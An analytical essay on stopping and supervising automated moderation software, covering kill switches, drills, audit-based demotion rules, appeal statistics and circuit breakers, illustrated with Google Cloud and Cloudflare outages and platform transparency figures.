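Google had built a stop into the feature that failed. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page kept by a Google customer, reproduces Google's full report. On 29 May, Google added a new check to the software that approves requests to its cloud services, along with a "red button" to turn it off. The new code contained a bug that only a certain kind of policy change could trigger, and none occurred during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system. It spread worldwide within seconds, and the software began crashing repeatedly.

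Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. The red button was part of the design but wasn't ready to use, so they needed about 15 more minutes to prepare it and up to another 15 to roll it out, figures that TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* also gives.

Pressing the button did not end the outage either. In a shorter report, Google (2025) wrote that all regions except one recovered at 12:48 p.m., about two hours after the outage started. In the remaining region, servers restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. They lacked the usual safeguard of waiting for random and increasingly long intervals between attempts. An organisation with thousands of servers could overload its switch database in the same way. Google's status page also depended on the failed systems, so the first public notice appeared about an hour after the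 crashes began.

Cloudflare's November outage lasted longer mainly because staff didn't know what to stop. At 11:05 UTC a change in database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query produced a file listing the features, or traits of a web request, that the bot-detection model uses. The duplicates pushed the file past the software's limit of 200 features, and servers that loaded it failed. Cloudflare's system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some versions were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The company's status page, which another provider hosted, happened to go down at the same time, and staff suspected an attack.

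By 13:37 staff were confident that the file was to blame, but they did not stop its distribution until 14:24. They then sent out an older version. Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, lists "more global kill switches for features" among the remedies. A switch for bot detection might have saved most of the 47 minutes after 13:37. Switches would have shortened the two hours before 13:37 only if staff had also used them to find the cause, turning off one feature after another to see whether the errors stopped. *Code Orange* puts the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the three hours in Prince's timeline.

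Staff and customers also had trouble reaching the controls. *Code Orange* acknowledges that in both Cloudflare outages the company's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed, and that some internal systems were down because they depended on others that had failed. In the November outage, customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings because the login page relied on Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that tells people from bots, which was also down.

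In December the kill switch itself triggered the failure. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, so at 08:47 UTC they used the kill switch to turn off its rules. They had used the switch several times before and followed a written procedure, but had never applied it to a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules.

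The switch correctly skipped the rule. Another piece of code then looked for the rule's result, found nothing and failed. The affected websites, which accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, returned errors until 09:12. The bug had been in the code for many years, and Cloudflare's newer software did not have it.

Something similar could happen on the example platform. Suppose one program writes to sellers about both bans and payout holds, and it needs the date of a ban to write the ban letter. If an operator freezes a half-finished ban, there is no date, so the program crashes and sellers whose payouts are on hold don't get their letters either. The software reliability blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) still strongly favours kill switches, because software will always end up doing something unexpected and operators with more controls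 can respond better. That seems right, but the December outage is a good reason to test each switch on each kind of action before an emergency.

In both outages, a faulty setting reached Cloudflare's whole network almost at once. The company's main remedy is a plan to release every configuration change in stages and reverse it automatically if errors rise. This makes fast stops harder, because Cloudflare's kill switch used the same delivery system as its other settings. *Code Orange* argues that near-instant changes are rarely necessary, but an emergency stop is one of the exceptions. The example platform could apply reductions in autonomy immediately and release increases in stages, starting with one server. This would not have prevented the December outage, because the harmful change was itself a stop.

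A manual control can also fail for the same reason as the automatic one it is meant to replace. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power cut at a UK data centre on 20 October 2026. The backup generators did not start because their controller detected live voltage on a supply line that staff had disconnected for repairs. Staff then tried to transfer the load remotely through the same controller, which blocked them because of the same reading. By the time they switched to the standby supply, the batteries had run out, and power took about an hour to return. The equivalent mistake on the example platform would be to have operators reach the ban switch through ordinary user accounts, which the faulty ban software could close.

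### Running a drill

After the power cut, Google had the data centre's staff practise a revised emergency procedure twice per shift. Decision software probably needs less frequent drills. The example platform has nine switches: three for its classes, one for the global freeze, and five for the faults that cross classes. One drill a week would cover them all in about two months. Engineers should also repeat the relevant drill whenever they change the execution software.

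The drills should run on the live system, because a test copy may lack the forgotten scripts and unusual settings that cause trouble. A short live freeze also adds little work, since a ten-minute global freeze affects about 63 automatic decisions and the reviewers have enough spare capacity to clear them the same day.

Real bans are too infrequent, however, to measure how quickly the switch works. The software issues 900 a day, or one about every 96 seconds, so a switch that took a full minute to work might let no bans through and appear to work instantly. The drill team therefore creates a few thousand test accounts and sends 120 test bans a minute through the real queue and servers.

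The main measurement is the *time to stop*, which runs from the moment somebody decides to stop the bans until the last ban takes effect. The team also counts the bans that slip through. It should count them by looking at the accounts themselves, since a program that bypasses the check probably bypasses the execution software's log as well. One drill might go like this:

| Time | Event | Test bans since the previous row |
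| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:00:00 | The drill leader decides to stop bans | – |
| 14:01:40 | The operator reaches the switch and presses it | 200 |
| 14:01:45 | Nine of the ten servers stop | 10 |
| 14:02:10 | The tenth, which has lost contact, stops when its copy of the record is 30 seconds old | 5 |
| 14:15:00 | An old clean-up script with its own credential closes a batch of accounts | 20 |

The time to stop is 15 minutes, although the ten servers stopped after 130 seconds. Someone has to add the check to the script and add the script's credential to the revocation list. If the team had ended the drill at 14:05, nobody would have discovered the script.

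Of the 235 test bans, 200 took effect in the 100 seconds before the operator pressed anything. Halving that delay would prevent 100 bans, whereas instant delivery to the nine healthy servers would prevent fewer than ten. If most of the delay went on finding the device that generates login codes, money this platform spent on faster delivery would mostly be wasted until the login improved.

The time to stop does not include the time people need to notice and understand a fault, which took up most of Cloudflare's November outage. In an emergency, this could easily take longer than everything in the table. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At 120 bans a minute, the example platform would issue 3,600 bans in that time, so the same deadline would be far too slow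 for a surge there.

Some drills should begin with the normal tools unavailable. The team blocks the operator's access to the staff login, the administration page and the office chat, then asks them to carry out the same stop. The operator needs a printed list of phone numbers and another way in, such as a separately hosted computer with its own login. Cloudflare is reviewing its "break glass" procedures, which give certain staff extra access in an emergency, and plans to hold training exercises more often.

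An emergency route also gives intruders another way in, so it should be able to lower autonomy levels but never raise them. Every use should immediately alert several people, because a fraudster could still use the route to stop the payout holds and collect stolen money a day later.

Before ending a drill, the team restarts one server to confirm that bans stay frozen. The team then releases the switch and watches the test accounts for another 15 minutes. If any of the cancelled bans take effect, some program has kept a copy of the queue, and the team has to find that program before the next drill.

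## Automatic demotion when precision falls or reversals rise

A drill shows how quickly a switch works once somebody has decided to use it. When a model gets worse slowly, people might never decide to use the switch, because each wrongful ban looks like an ordinary mistake. A demotion rule lets them decide in advance. On the example platform, the rule moves bans from action to advice when precision falls below 95%. At 900 automatic bans a day, that threshold still allows 45 wrongful ones.

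### Measuring precision by audit

Each week, the platform estimates precision by having reviewers re-decide a random sample of 200 of its 6,300 automatic bans. At 100 unaided cases per reviewer per day, this takes two reviewer-days, or about 1.4% of the team's weekly capacity.

The platform must draw the sample from all the decisions the software made alone, which requires records of which decisions those were. Large companies' records are not always consistent enough for this. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared a public database of individual moderation decisions with each platform's summary report, both of which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. For the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but labelled none of their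 individual decisions as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly.

The reviewers should not see the model's score or know that they are auditing a ban, since people tend to agree with a decision already made. The simplest way to do this is to mix the 200 cases into the ordinary queue, where they look like any other case awaiting a decision.

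Reviewers also make mistakes, which distort the measured error rate. If 5% of bans are wrongful, and reviewers recognise 90% of those but misjudge 3% of the correct bans as wrongful, they will report an error rate of about 7.4%, because there are far more correct bans to misjudge. A second reviewer should therefore check every alleged error before it counts.

A change in how cases are reviewed can also look like a change in the software. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a rise in several estimates of how common violating content was, and attributes it largely to new reviewer training and workflows, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples. The platform should recheck a batch of old cases whenever it changes its instructions to reviewers.

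### Turning the audit into a trigger

If precision is exactly 95%, a sample of 200 contains 10 wrongful bans on average, but the number varies by chance from week to week. The platform therefore sets its limit above 10 and demotes the class when a sample contains 16 or more.

The binomial formula gives the probability of finding exactly *k* errors when the true error rate is *p*:

P(*k*) = C(200, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*)

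Here C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bans out of 200. The chance of demotion is the sum of P(*k*) for every *k* from 16 upwards. The *false-alarm rate*, the chance of demoting a class that is still at its floor, is this sum with *p* at 5%, which comes to 4.4%. With *p* at 10%, the sum is 85.7%, which is the *detection rate*, the chance that one week's audit catches a doubling of errors.

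| True precision | Average errors in 200 | Chance of demotion in one week | Chance of at least one demotion in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 6 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 96% | 8 | 0.7% | 31% |
| 95% | 10 | 4.4% | 91% |
| 93% | 14 | 33% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 20 | 86% | almost 100% |

The platform runs the audit 52 times a year, and each audit has a 4.4% false-alarm rate. A class that stays exactly at its floor therefore has about a 90% chance of at least one false demotion in a year (1 − 0.956^52), and the average is 2.3.

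The calculation assumes that the class's precision is exactly at the floor. At 97% precision, the same rule would cause a false demotion about once in 50 years. Much of the false alarm problem comes from setting the floor at the software's normal precision, so the platform should first measure that precision and then set the floor clearly below it.

Raising the limit to 21 errors also reduces the chance of a false demotion within a year to about 6%, but it lowers the chance of catching a doubling of errors in any one week from 86% to 44%.

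Bigger samples avoid this trade-off. If the platform audited 800 bans a week and demoted the class at 60 errors, it would catch a doubling of the error rate in over 99% of weeks, with about a 7% chance of a false demotion within a year. The audits would take eight reviewer-days a week, or 6% of the team's capacity, which seems well worth it for permanent bans. A smaller team, or one whose cases take hours each, needs to learn more from the audits it has time to do.

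### Rules that carry evidence forward

A weekly rule counts only the current week's errors, so four weeks with 15 errors each would never trigger the 16-error rule, even though 60 errors in 800 bans is strong evidence of a problem. If the platform combined evidence across weeks, it could act on such a run and be less easily misled by one bad week.

One way to do this is to imagine a bet against the software. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, and each audited ban changes it. A wrongful ban is twice as likely if the error rate is 10% as if it is 5%, so it doubles the stake. A correct ban is slightly less likely (90% against 95%), so it multiplies the stake by 90/95, or 18/19. After any number of audits:

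stake = 2^(wrongful bans) × (18/19)^(correct bans)

At an error rate of exactly 5%, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1. At lower error rates, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game goes on and however often somebody checks. Methods with this property are called *anytime-valid*. If the platform demotes the class when the stake reaches 20, the chance of a false demotion is at most 5% over the system's whole life.

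If the first 200 audited bans include 18 wrongful ones, the stake is 2^18 × (18/19)^182, or about 14, and the class keeps its level. With 19 wrongful bans, the stake is about 29 and the class is demoted. Auditors can update the stake after every case, so they don't have to wait for the end of the week. If the error rate has already doubled to 10% when auditing starts, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 160 audited bans on average.

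A *sequential test* adds a lower limit to the same calculation. If the stake falls to 1/20, the audit ends and the software passes. The chance of this happening when the true error rate is 10% is also at most 5%. This test suits a question with a definite end, such as whether a new model version is safe to keep.

The betting test works badly as a permanent alarm. After a year of ordinary weeks with 10 errors each, the gambler's stake is so close to zero that it would take about 43 weeks of doubled errors to raise it to 20. A serious new fault could therefore continue for most of a year before triggering the alarm.

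A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the stake fall below its starting value. In a week of 200 audits, the stake grows if there are 15 or more errors and shrinks if there are 14 or fewer. The platform can therefore replace the multiplication with a simple running score:

new score = old score + errors this week − 14, or 0 if that is negative

The rule demotes the class when the score reaches 8. If five weekly audits find 11, 17, 15, 13 and 19 errors, the weekly scores are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 8, and the class is demoted in the fifth week, although no single week had as many as 21 errors.

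Resetting the score to zero gives up the lifelong guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually occur. The rules can be usefully compared by the average time each takes to demote the class.

| True error rate | 16 errors in one week | 21 errors in one week | CUSUM score of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (false alarm) | 23 weeks | 860 weeks | 970 weeks |
| 7% | 3 weeks | 24 weeks | 11 weeks |
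| 10% | 1.2 weeks | 2.3 weeks | 1.9 weeks |

The CUSUM gives slightly fewer false alarms than the 21-error rule and detects a rise in the error rate to 7% in less than half the time. At 7%, the software issues 126 more wrongful bans a week than it would at its floor, so the CUSUM's earlier detection prevents about 1,600 wrongful bans. If the error rate suddenly doubles, the two rules' detection times differ by only a few days.

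### Separate limits for demotion and promotion

After a demotion, the software still produces recommendations, and the platform can keep auditing those that would have been automatic bans. If the platform restored the class as soon as an audit found fewer than 16 errors, the class would change level about 23 times a year even if the software stayed the same, because with a true error rate of 7%, 33% of audits find 16 or more errors. Reviewers would never know how much work to expect the following week.

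The remedy is to require better results for promotion than for keeping a level. If promotion requires 6 errors or fewer, a class with a 7% error rate passes about 1% of its audits and changes level about once a year. A class that has improved to 3% passes 61% of its audits, so it usually waits a week or two for promotion. A class with 7 to 15 errors stays at its current level.

A low count should also make the class eligible for promotion, but not promote it automatically. Data Science Dojo's *Graduated autonomy for AI agents* recommends making demotion automatic and requiring both evidence and explicit sign-off for promotion. This makes sense here because a mistaken promotion closes people's accounts, while a mistaken demotion only adds some reviewing time. The platform will also want to know that somebody has fixed the fault before it restores automation.

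### Using appeals as a signal

Appeals seem to provide an audit without extra work, because users pick out the suspect decisions and reviewers have to recheck those anyway. Reversals as a share of all bans follow the error rate fairly closely, as long as users' willingness to appeal stays the same.

On the example platform, 20% of wrongly banned users appeal, compared with 2% of rightly banned users. We assume for simplicity that reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

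| | 5% of bans wrong | 10% of bans wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful bans a day | 45 | 90 |
| Appeals from wrongly banned users | 9 | 18 |
| Appeals from rightly banned users | 17.1 | 16.2 |
| Reversals as a share of all bans | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 34% | 53% |

When errors double, reversals per ban also double, but the reversed share of appeals rises only by about half, because the extra successful appeals also increase the total number of appeals. A rule that demotes the class when the reversal rate doubles would catch this fault if the platform measured reversals as a share of all bans. If it measured them as a share of appeals, the rate would have to rise from 34% to 69%, and the rule would not fire until errors reached about 18%.

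The share of appeals that are reversed also depends on how often rightly banned users appeal. If a template for appeal letters starts to circulate and these users appeal twice as often, at 4%, then the reversed share with doubled errors is about 36%. That is almost the same as before the fault, so the doubling of errors would not show up in the reversed share.

Measuring reversals as a share of all bans avoids that problem, but it can still miss a rise in wrongful bans, which is more serious. If the new errors fall mainly on people who rarely appeal, perhaps because they can't read the language of the ban notice, the appeal rate among wrongly banned users might drop from 20% to 10%. The platform would then reverse 9 of 90 wrongful bans a day, the same number as when there were 45, and only a random audit would reveal the increase.

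Appeals also arrive late, because a seller may not discover a ban for days and then needs time to gather documents. If a faulty model doubles the number of bans to 1,800 a day, the first week's reversals will still come mostly from older bans. With reversals still at 9 a day, the reversal rate appears to fall from 1% to 0.5%. The platform should group bans by the week in which it issued them and compare groups of the same age, for example by the share reversed within 14 days. This removes the distortion, but the platform must still wait 14 days for each group's result.

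Still, chance affects reversal counts much less than audit results, because at a 5% error rate the platform sees about 63 reversals a week but only 10 errors in its audit. A jump in reversals is a good reason to order an extra audit of 200 recent bans straight away, which two reviewers can finish in a day. The platform can then use the result to decide whether to demote the class.

### What published reversal figures can tell

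Real figures show how far apart the two denominators can be. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans from its AI services, how many appeals it receives and how many of those succeed. The late 2024 figures come from Anthropic (2025) and the early 2026 figures from Anthropic (2026). The late 2025 figures come from the article *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs and Billing Separately*, which relays the company's numbers. The last row covers decisions by US health insurers.

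| | Decisions | Share appealed | Reversed, share of appeals | Reversed, share of decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic bans, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Anthropic bans, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Anthropic bans, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |

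Between late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold and both of its reversal rates roughly tripled, while the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed. A rule triggered by a doubling of either rate would have fired. An increase in wrongful bans would explain the higher reversal rates, but so would more generous or more thorough handling of appeals. Anthropic does not report how many bans its software issued without a person's approval.

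The figures also don't show the error rate. If 20% of wrongly banned users appealed and all of them won, the 42,000 successful appeals in early 2026 would imply 210,000 wrongful bans, or 1.8% of all bans. If only 5% appealed and all won, they would imply 840,000, or 7.4%. A 95% precision floor allows an error rate of up to 5%, so an outsider cannot tell from the appeals whether Anthropic's bans would meet it.

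Medicare Advantage is the privately run part of the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning they must approve a treatment before they cover it. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 7.7% of requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

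The 80.7% covers only denials that were appealed, a small and selected group that presumably consists of the ones doctors thought they could win, so it doesn't show that four in five denials are wrong. KFF also notes that a successful appeal may only mean that the original request lacked a document. Unlike the seller whose tickets did arrive, such a patient may have received a correct decision on the evidence available at the time. The figures also vary widely by insurer. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6% of denials and CVS Health's 19.9%, while the share of appealed denials that were overturned ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

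In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests and overturned 67% of the decisions that people appealed, according to KFF's latest analysis, reported in Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* (2026). The overturned share was 47% for Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% for plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces. The 2025 figures come from a different set of disclosures than the 2024 figures, and the analysis covered 14 insurers, according to MedCity News' *KFF* (2026), so the differences between the two years don't show that denials rose or that successful appeals fell. Neither year's figures separate denials by software from denials by people, so they provide little evidence about automation itself.

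Users in the European Union have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). Reversals must be a much smaller share of all decisions, since Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million decisions by eight platforms in half a year. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.

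A reversal can have nothing to do with the original decision. One of these bodies, the Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, automatically decides for the user if the platform does not hand over the disputed content. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, reports that this happened in more than 7,000 of just over 10,000 decisions. In the nearly 3,000 cases that the centre could examine, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Including the automatic wins would raise the apparent failure rate to almost 90%.

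The gap is even wider for account bans. The centre received more than 4,600 admissible complaints about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the necessary material in fewer than 100. The centre found for the user in only about a third of the cases it could review. A demotion rule should therefore count a reversal only if somebody reviewed the case and found the decision wrong. Reversals caused by late files or missed deadlines are a reason to fix the appeals office.

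### Published error rates

The Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Trujillo and colleagues collected the platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025, the first period for which platforms had to use a common format. *Recall* is the share of violating content that the software catches.

| Platform | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
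| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| LinkedIn | 98.0% | 87.0% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Instagram | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 96.3% | 99.96% |
| Facebook | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| Pinterest | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Snapchat | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| YouTube, users' content | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Based on these figures, most platforms could meet a 95% floor, though Snapchat and YouTube's moderation of users' content would fall below it. But no outsider has checked the figures, and some are hard to believe. YouTube's recall, if taken literally, would mean that its software misses 998 of every 1,000 violations. The rules also require results for each official EU language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country and Pinterest gave no breakdown at all.

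Facebook also reported an *accuracy* of 100%, although 4% of its removals were wrong. Accuracy counts every correct decision, including decisions to leave ordinary posts alone, and nearly all posts are ordinary. An accuracy floor would therefore almost never trigger demotion, even if many people lost posts or accounts by mistake.

Software can meet a precision floor by acting only on the easiest cases. If the example platform raised its ban threshold from 0.95 to 0.99, precision would probably improve while more fraudsters kept their accounts. Auditors should therefore also sample accounts that the software left alone, to see what it misses.

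### Meta's cutback of automatic removals

In 2025 Meta did by hand roughly what a demotion rule would do automatically. It was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. The following month it announced that it would focus its automatic searches on illegal and severe violations and rely more on users' reports for milder ones.

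According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), staff audited the automated systems, turned off those that made too many mistakes while they worked on improving them, and raised the confidence the others needed before removing a post. They also began requiring several layers of review for some removals. Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the total reduction at more than 75%.

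These are reductions in the number of mistakes, and Meta was also removing much less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. At the same error rate, mistakes in that category would still have fallen by 54%. The digital rights organisation SMEX likewise calls the improvement a by-product of looking for fewer violations. That seems at least partly right, though a 75% reduction is probably too large for lower volume alone to explain.

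Meta later began to publish precision, which does not improve merely because the company removes fewer posts. In the third quarter of 2025, it was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the end of June 2026. If the figures are comparable, this is a modest improvement on the 80–90% implied by the estimate for December 2024. The latest figures are well below the 96% and 97% that Meta reported under the Digital Services Act, perhaps because the two sets cover different regions and kinds of removal. On the example platform, a class with a 10% error rate would be demoted within a week or two.

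Some kinds of harmful content rose slightly after the cutback. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of content on Facebook, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing during March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. Most other categories stayed about the same. A company's report on its own policy is not strong evidence, but it suggests that Meta could switch off its most error-prone systems without a large increase in harmful posts.

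A weekly audit would probably have missed one later fault. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025. If the example platform's errors doubled for two days, the average error rate for the week would be about 6.4%, and the 16-error rule would have roughly a one-in-five chance of catching the fault. Even if it did, the demotion would come after the fault had ended, so circuit breakers are needed to catch brief faults.

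### Thresholds that practitioners recommend

A post on the blog tianpan.co about autonomy levels for AI agents recommends automatic demotion if the error rate exceeds 5% over one hour, or if people override the agent twice as often as usual over four hours. Its conditions for promotion include an error rate below 0.5% on operations that change data, measured over 500 operations or 30 days, whichever takes longer. The post gives no data to support these numbers. Data Science Dojo also recommends automatic demotion but sets no numerical limits.

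The one-hour limit would work badly for bans. The example platform issues about 38 automatic bans an hour, so two wrongful bans would exceed 5%. Even if the software were 99% precise, this would happen in about 1 hour in 18, and the chance of a false demotion on a given day would be about 75%. Somebody would also have to recheck every ban within the hour. The limit may suit an agent that performs thousands of operations an hour and whose errors show up immediately, such as failed database updates.

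The promotion rule is more reasonable but still weaker than it looks. An agent with a true error rate of 1%, twice the permitted level, has about a 12% chance of making two or fewer errors in 500 operations and so passing that part of the test by luck.

Without evidence for any particular number, an organisation has to set its own limits by weighing the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the platform wrongly demotes its bans for a week, reviewers get 6,300 extra cases, which take 42 reviewer-days with the software's advice, and the team has room for that. If the platform fails to notice a doubling of errors for a week, 315 more people lose their accounts by mistake. On those figures, even the 16-error rule is defensible for bans, despite its two or three false alarms a year.

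The balance is different for spam removals. A demotion would add 5,400 cases a day to the reviewers' usual 1,000, and they can decide at most 3,000. A wrongly removed post, by contrast, is easy to restore. The platform should therefore use a CUSUM or a larger sample for spam removals, and accept that it will sometimes take longer to notice that the filter has got worse.

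## Circuit breakers on speed, volume and loss

Two reviewers need a day to recheck 200 bans. A faulty program that bans 120 accounts a minute would ban 172,800 in that time, so audits and appeals are too slow to stop it. A circuit breaker uses faster signals, such as the number of bans in the past hour or the amount of money on hold. These signals show only that something unusual is happening, because they count correct and wrongful bans alike.

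### The three states of a software breaker

The software pattern that Fowler described protects one program from the failure of another. The example platform handles 10,000 cases a day, or about seven a minute, and for each one its software might look up the account's age in a separate database. If the database stops responding, every lookup waits until it times out, and cases pile up.

A circuit breaker between the two programs prevents the pile-up by blocking further lookups once too many have failed. It later lets a trial call through to check whether the other program has recovered, as a 2010 blog summary of Nygard's *Release It!* explains. The names of its three states come from electrical wiring, where current flows only through a closed circuit. A *closed* breaker lets lookups through, and an *open* one refuses them immediately. A *half-open* breaker lets a few trial lookups through,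 then closes if they succeed or opens again if they fail.

Four settings control this behaviour. The values here are only illustrations.

| Setting | Example | If it is too low | If it is too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error threshold | 50% of lookups in the past five minutes | Brief hiccups open the breaker | Lookups keep going to a broken database |
| Minimum volume | 20 lookups | One failure out of two opens the breaker | The breaker does nothing in quiet periods |
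| Waiting time | 1 minute | Trials burden a database that is still recovering | Lookups stay blocked after the database has recovered |
| Trial requests | 5 | One lucky success closes the breaker | The trial itself can overload the database |

Some breakers have a fifth setting, a shorter timeout for trial calls than for ordinary ones, so each trial ties up the software for less time if the database is still down. *Napkin Problem 11* describes this setting in Semian.

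While the breaker is open, someone has to decide what happens to the work it holds up. Fowler suggests queueing a credit card authorisation to deal with later, which amounts to choosing a safe state. He also wants operations staff to be able to trip or reset a breaker by hand.

A circuit breaker on decisions protects people from the program. It has to count the decisions themselves rather than errors, because the software that carries out a ban reports success whether or not the ban was right.

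### A limit for automatic bans

The platform normally issues 37.5 automatic bans an hour. Suppose an engineer starts a job meant to rescore a few test accounts, but it runs on every old account and bans honest sellers. The platform could set the breaker to trip at 75 bans in the past 60 minutes (twice the normal number) or at 150 (four times).

When the job starts, the past hour already contains about 37.5 ordinary bans. New ordinary bans replace the ones that drop out of the 60-minute window, so only the job's bans raise the total:

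wrongful bans before the breaker trips = limit − normal bans an hour

This comes to about 38 at the lower setting and 113 at the higher one. A faster fault trips the breaker sooner but closes no more accounts before it trips. But if the total rate stays below the limit, the breaker may never trip.

| Total bans during the fault | Limit of 75 an hour | Limit of 150 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 a minute | Trips after 19 seconds and 38 wrongful bans | Trips after 57 seconds and 113 wrongful bans |
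| 375 an hour | Trips after 7 minutes and 38 wrongful bans | Trips after 20 minutes and 113 wrongful bans |
| 113 an hour | Trips after 30 minutes and 38 wrongful bans | Probably does not trip that day: 1,800 wrongful bans |
| 45 an hour | Does not trip: 180 wrongful bans a day | Does not trip: 180 wrongful bans a day |

The weekly audit should catch the last fault. With 180 extra wrongful bans a day, about one automatic ban in five is wrong, and a sample of 200 would almost certainly reveal the problem.

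The higher limit's one advantage is that it avoids some false trips. If the software correctly bans a ring of 80 fraudulent accounts in one hour, the total reaches about 118, which trips the lower limit but not the higher one. But a false trip on bans does little harm, because the reviewers can handle all the bans, so 75 looks like the better choice. A limit of 60 would spare another 15 accounts per fault, but chance alone would then trip the breaker about four times a year, even if the platform checked the count only once an hour.

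These figures assume that bans arrive evenly around the clock. If the evening rate is normally double the average, a limit of 75 will trip most evenings, so the platform should set a separate limit for each hour of the day. Quiet hours need a limit that is a higher multiple of their normal rate. If 10 bans an hour are normal, a limit of 20 would trip by chance about once in 290 such hours, while a limit of 30 would almost never trip by chance.

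A count also misses any fault that leaves the volume unchanged. The ban class receives only 1,000 cases a day, so even if the model banned all of them, bans would rise only from 37.5 to about 42 an hour. The breaker guards against runaway jobs, loops and floods of false reports, but not against a model that has become bad at judging ordinary cases.

The ten servers have to share one count. If each applied the limit of 75 to its own bans, together they could issue almost 750 an hour. Once the breaker has tripped, it should stay open until somebody has looked at the bans. A half-open state makes little sense here, because the software cannot check within minutes whether its trial bans were right. If the breaker reset itself after an hour, the count for the past hour would be zero, and the faulty job could ban another 75 sellers before the next trip, or about 1,800 a day.

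### Limits on groups, money and repeated actions

A fault can do serious harm to a small group without much effect on the total. Suppose the platform has 4,000 sellers in one country and normally bans two of them a day. If the model starts misreading that country's identity documents, it might ban 60 in a day. This adds fewer than three bans an hour to the platform's total but removes 1.5% of the country's sellers. A limit of 0.5% a day would stop the bans at 20. In a country with 100 sellers, 0.5% is less than one person, so the rule also needs a minimum number of bans, perhaps five.

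A limit on the number of payout holds counts a $20 hold the same as a $20,000 one. If the average hold is $200, the software holds about $540,000 a day. A fault that adds 30 holds of $20,000 raises the number of holds by about 1% but more than doubles the amount held. A daily limit of $1 million on the total amount held would catch it. Money leaving the platform needs its own, tighter limit, since the platform rarely recovers a payment.

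Repeated action on one record is often the clearest sign of a loop. If a reviewer reopens a seller's account and the software bans it again an hour later, the platform should not wait for a pattern before it intervenes. It can set the limit on automatic bans after a reviewer's reversal to zero, so that the software cannot ban the account again on its own.

ServiceNow's kill switch for AI agents applies a much looser limit of this kind. By default, a trigger counts as runaway if it starts the same agent at least five times in 24 hours on each of at least 25 records. Even the strictest mode disables a trigger only after three such days in a row, by which time the agent has run at least 375 times. At the default settings, a trigger that fired 1,000 times a day on a single record would never count as runaway. Administrators can change the numbers, but the check runs only once a day. The company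 presents the feature mainly as protection against charges for useless activity. A three-day delay may be acceptable for that purpose, but it would be far too long for bans or payments.

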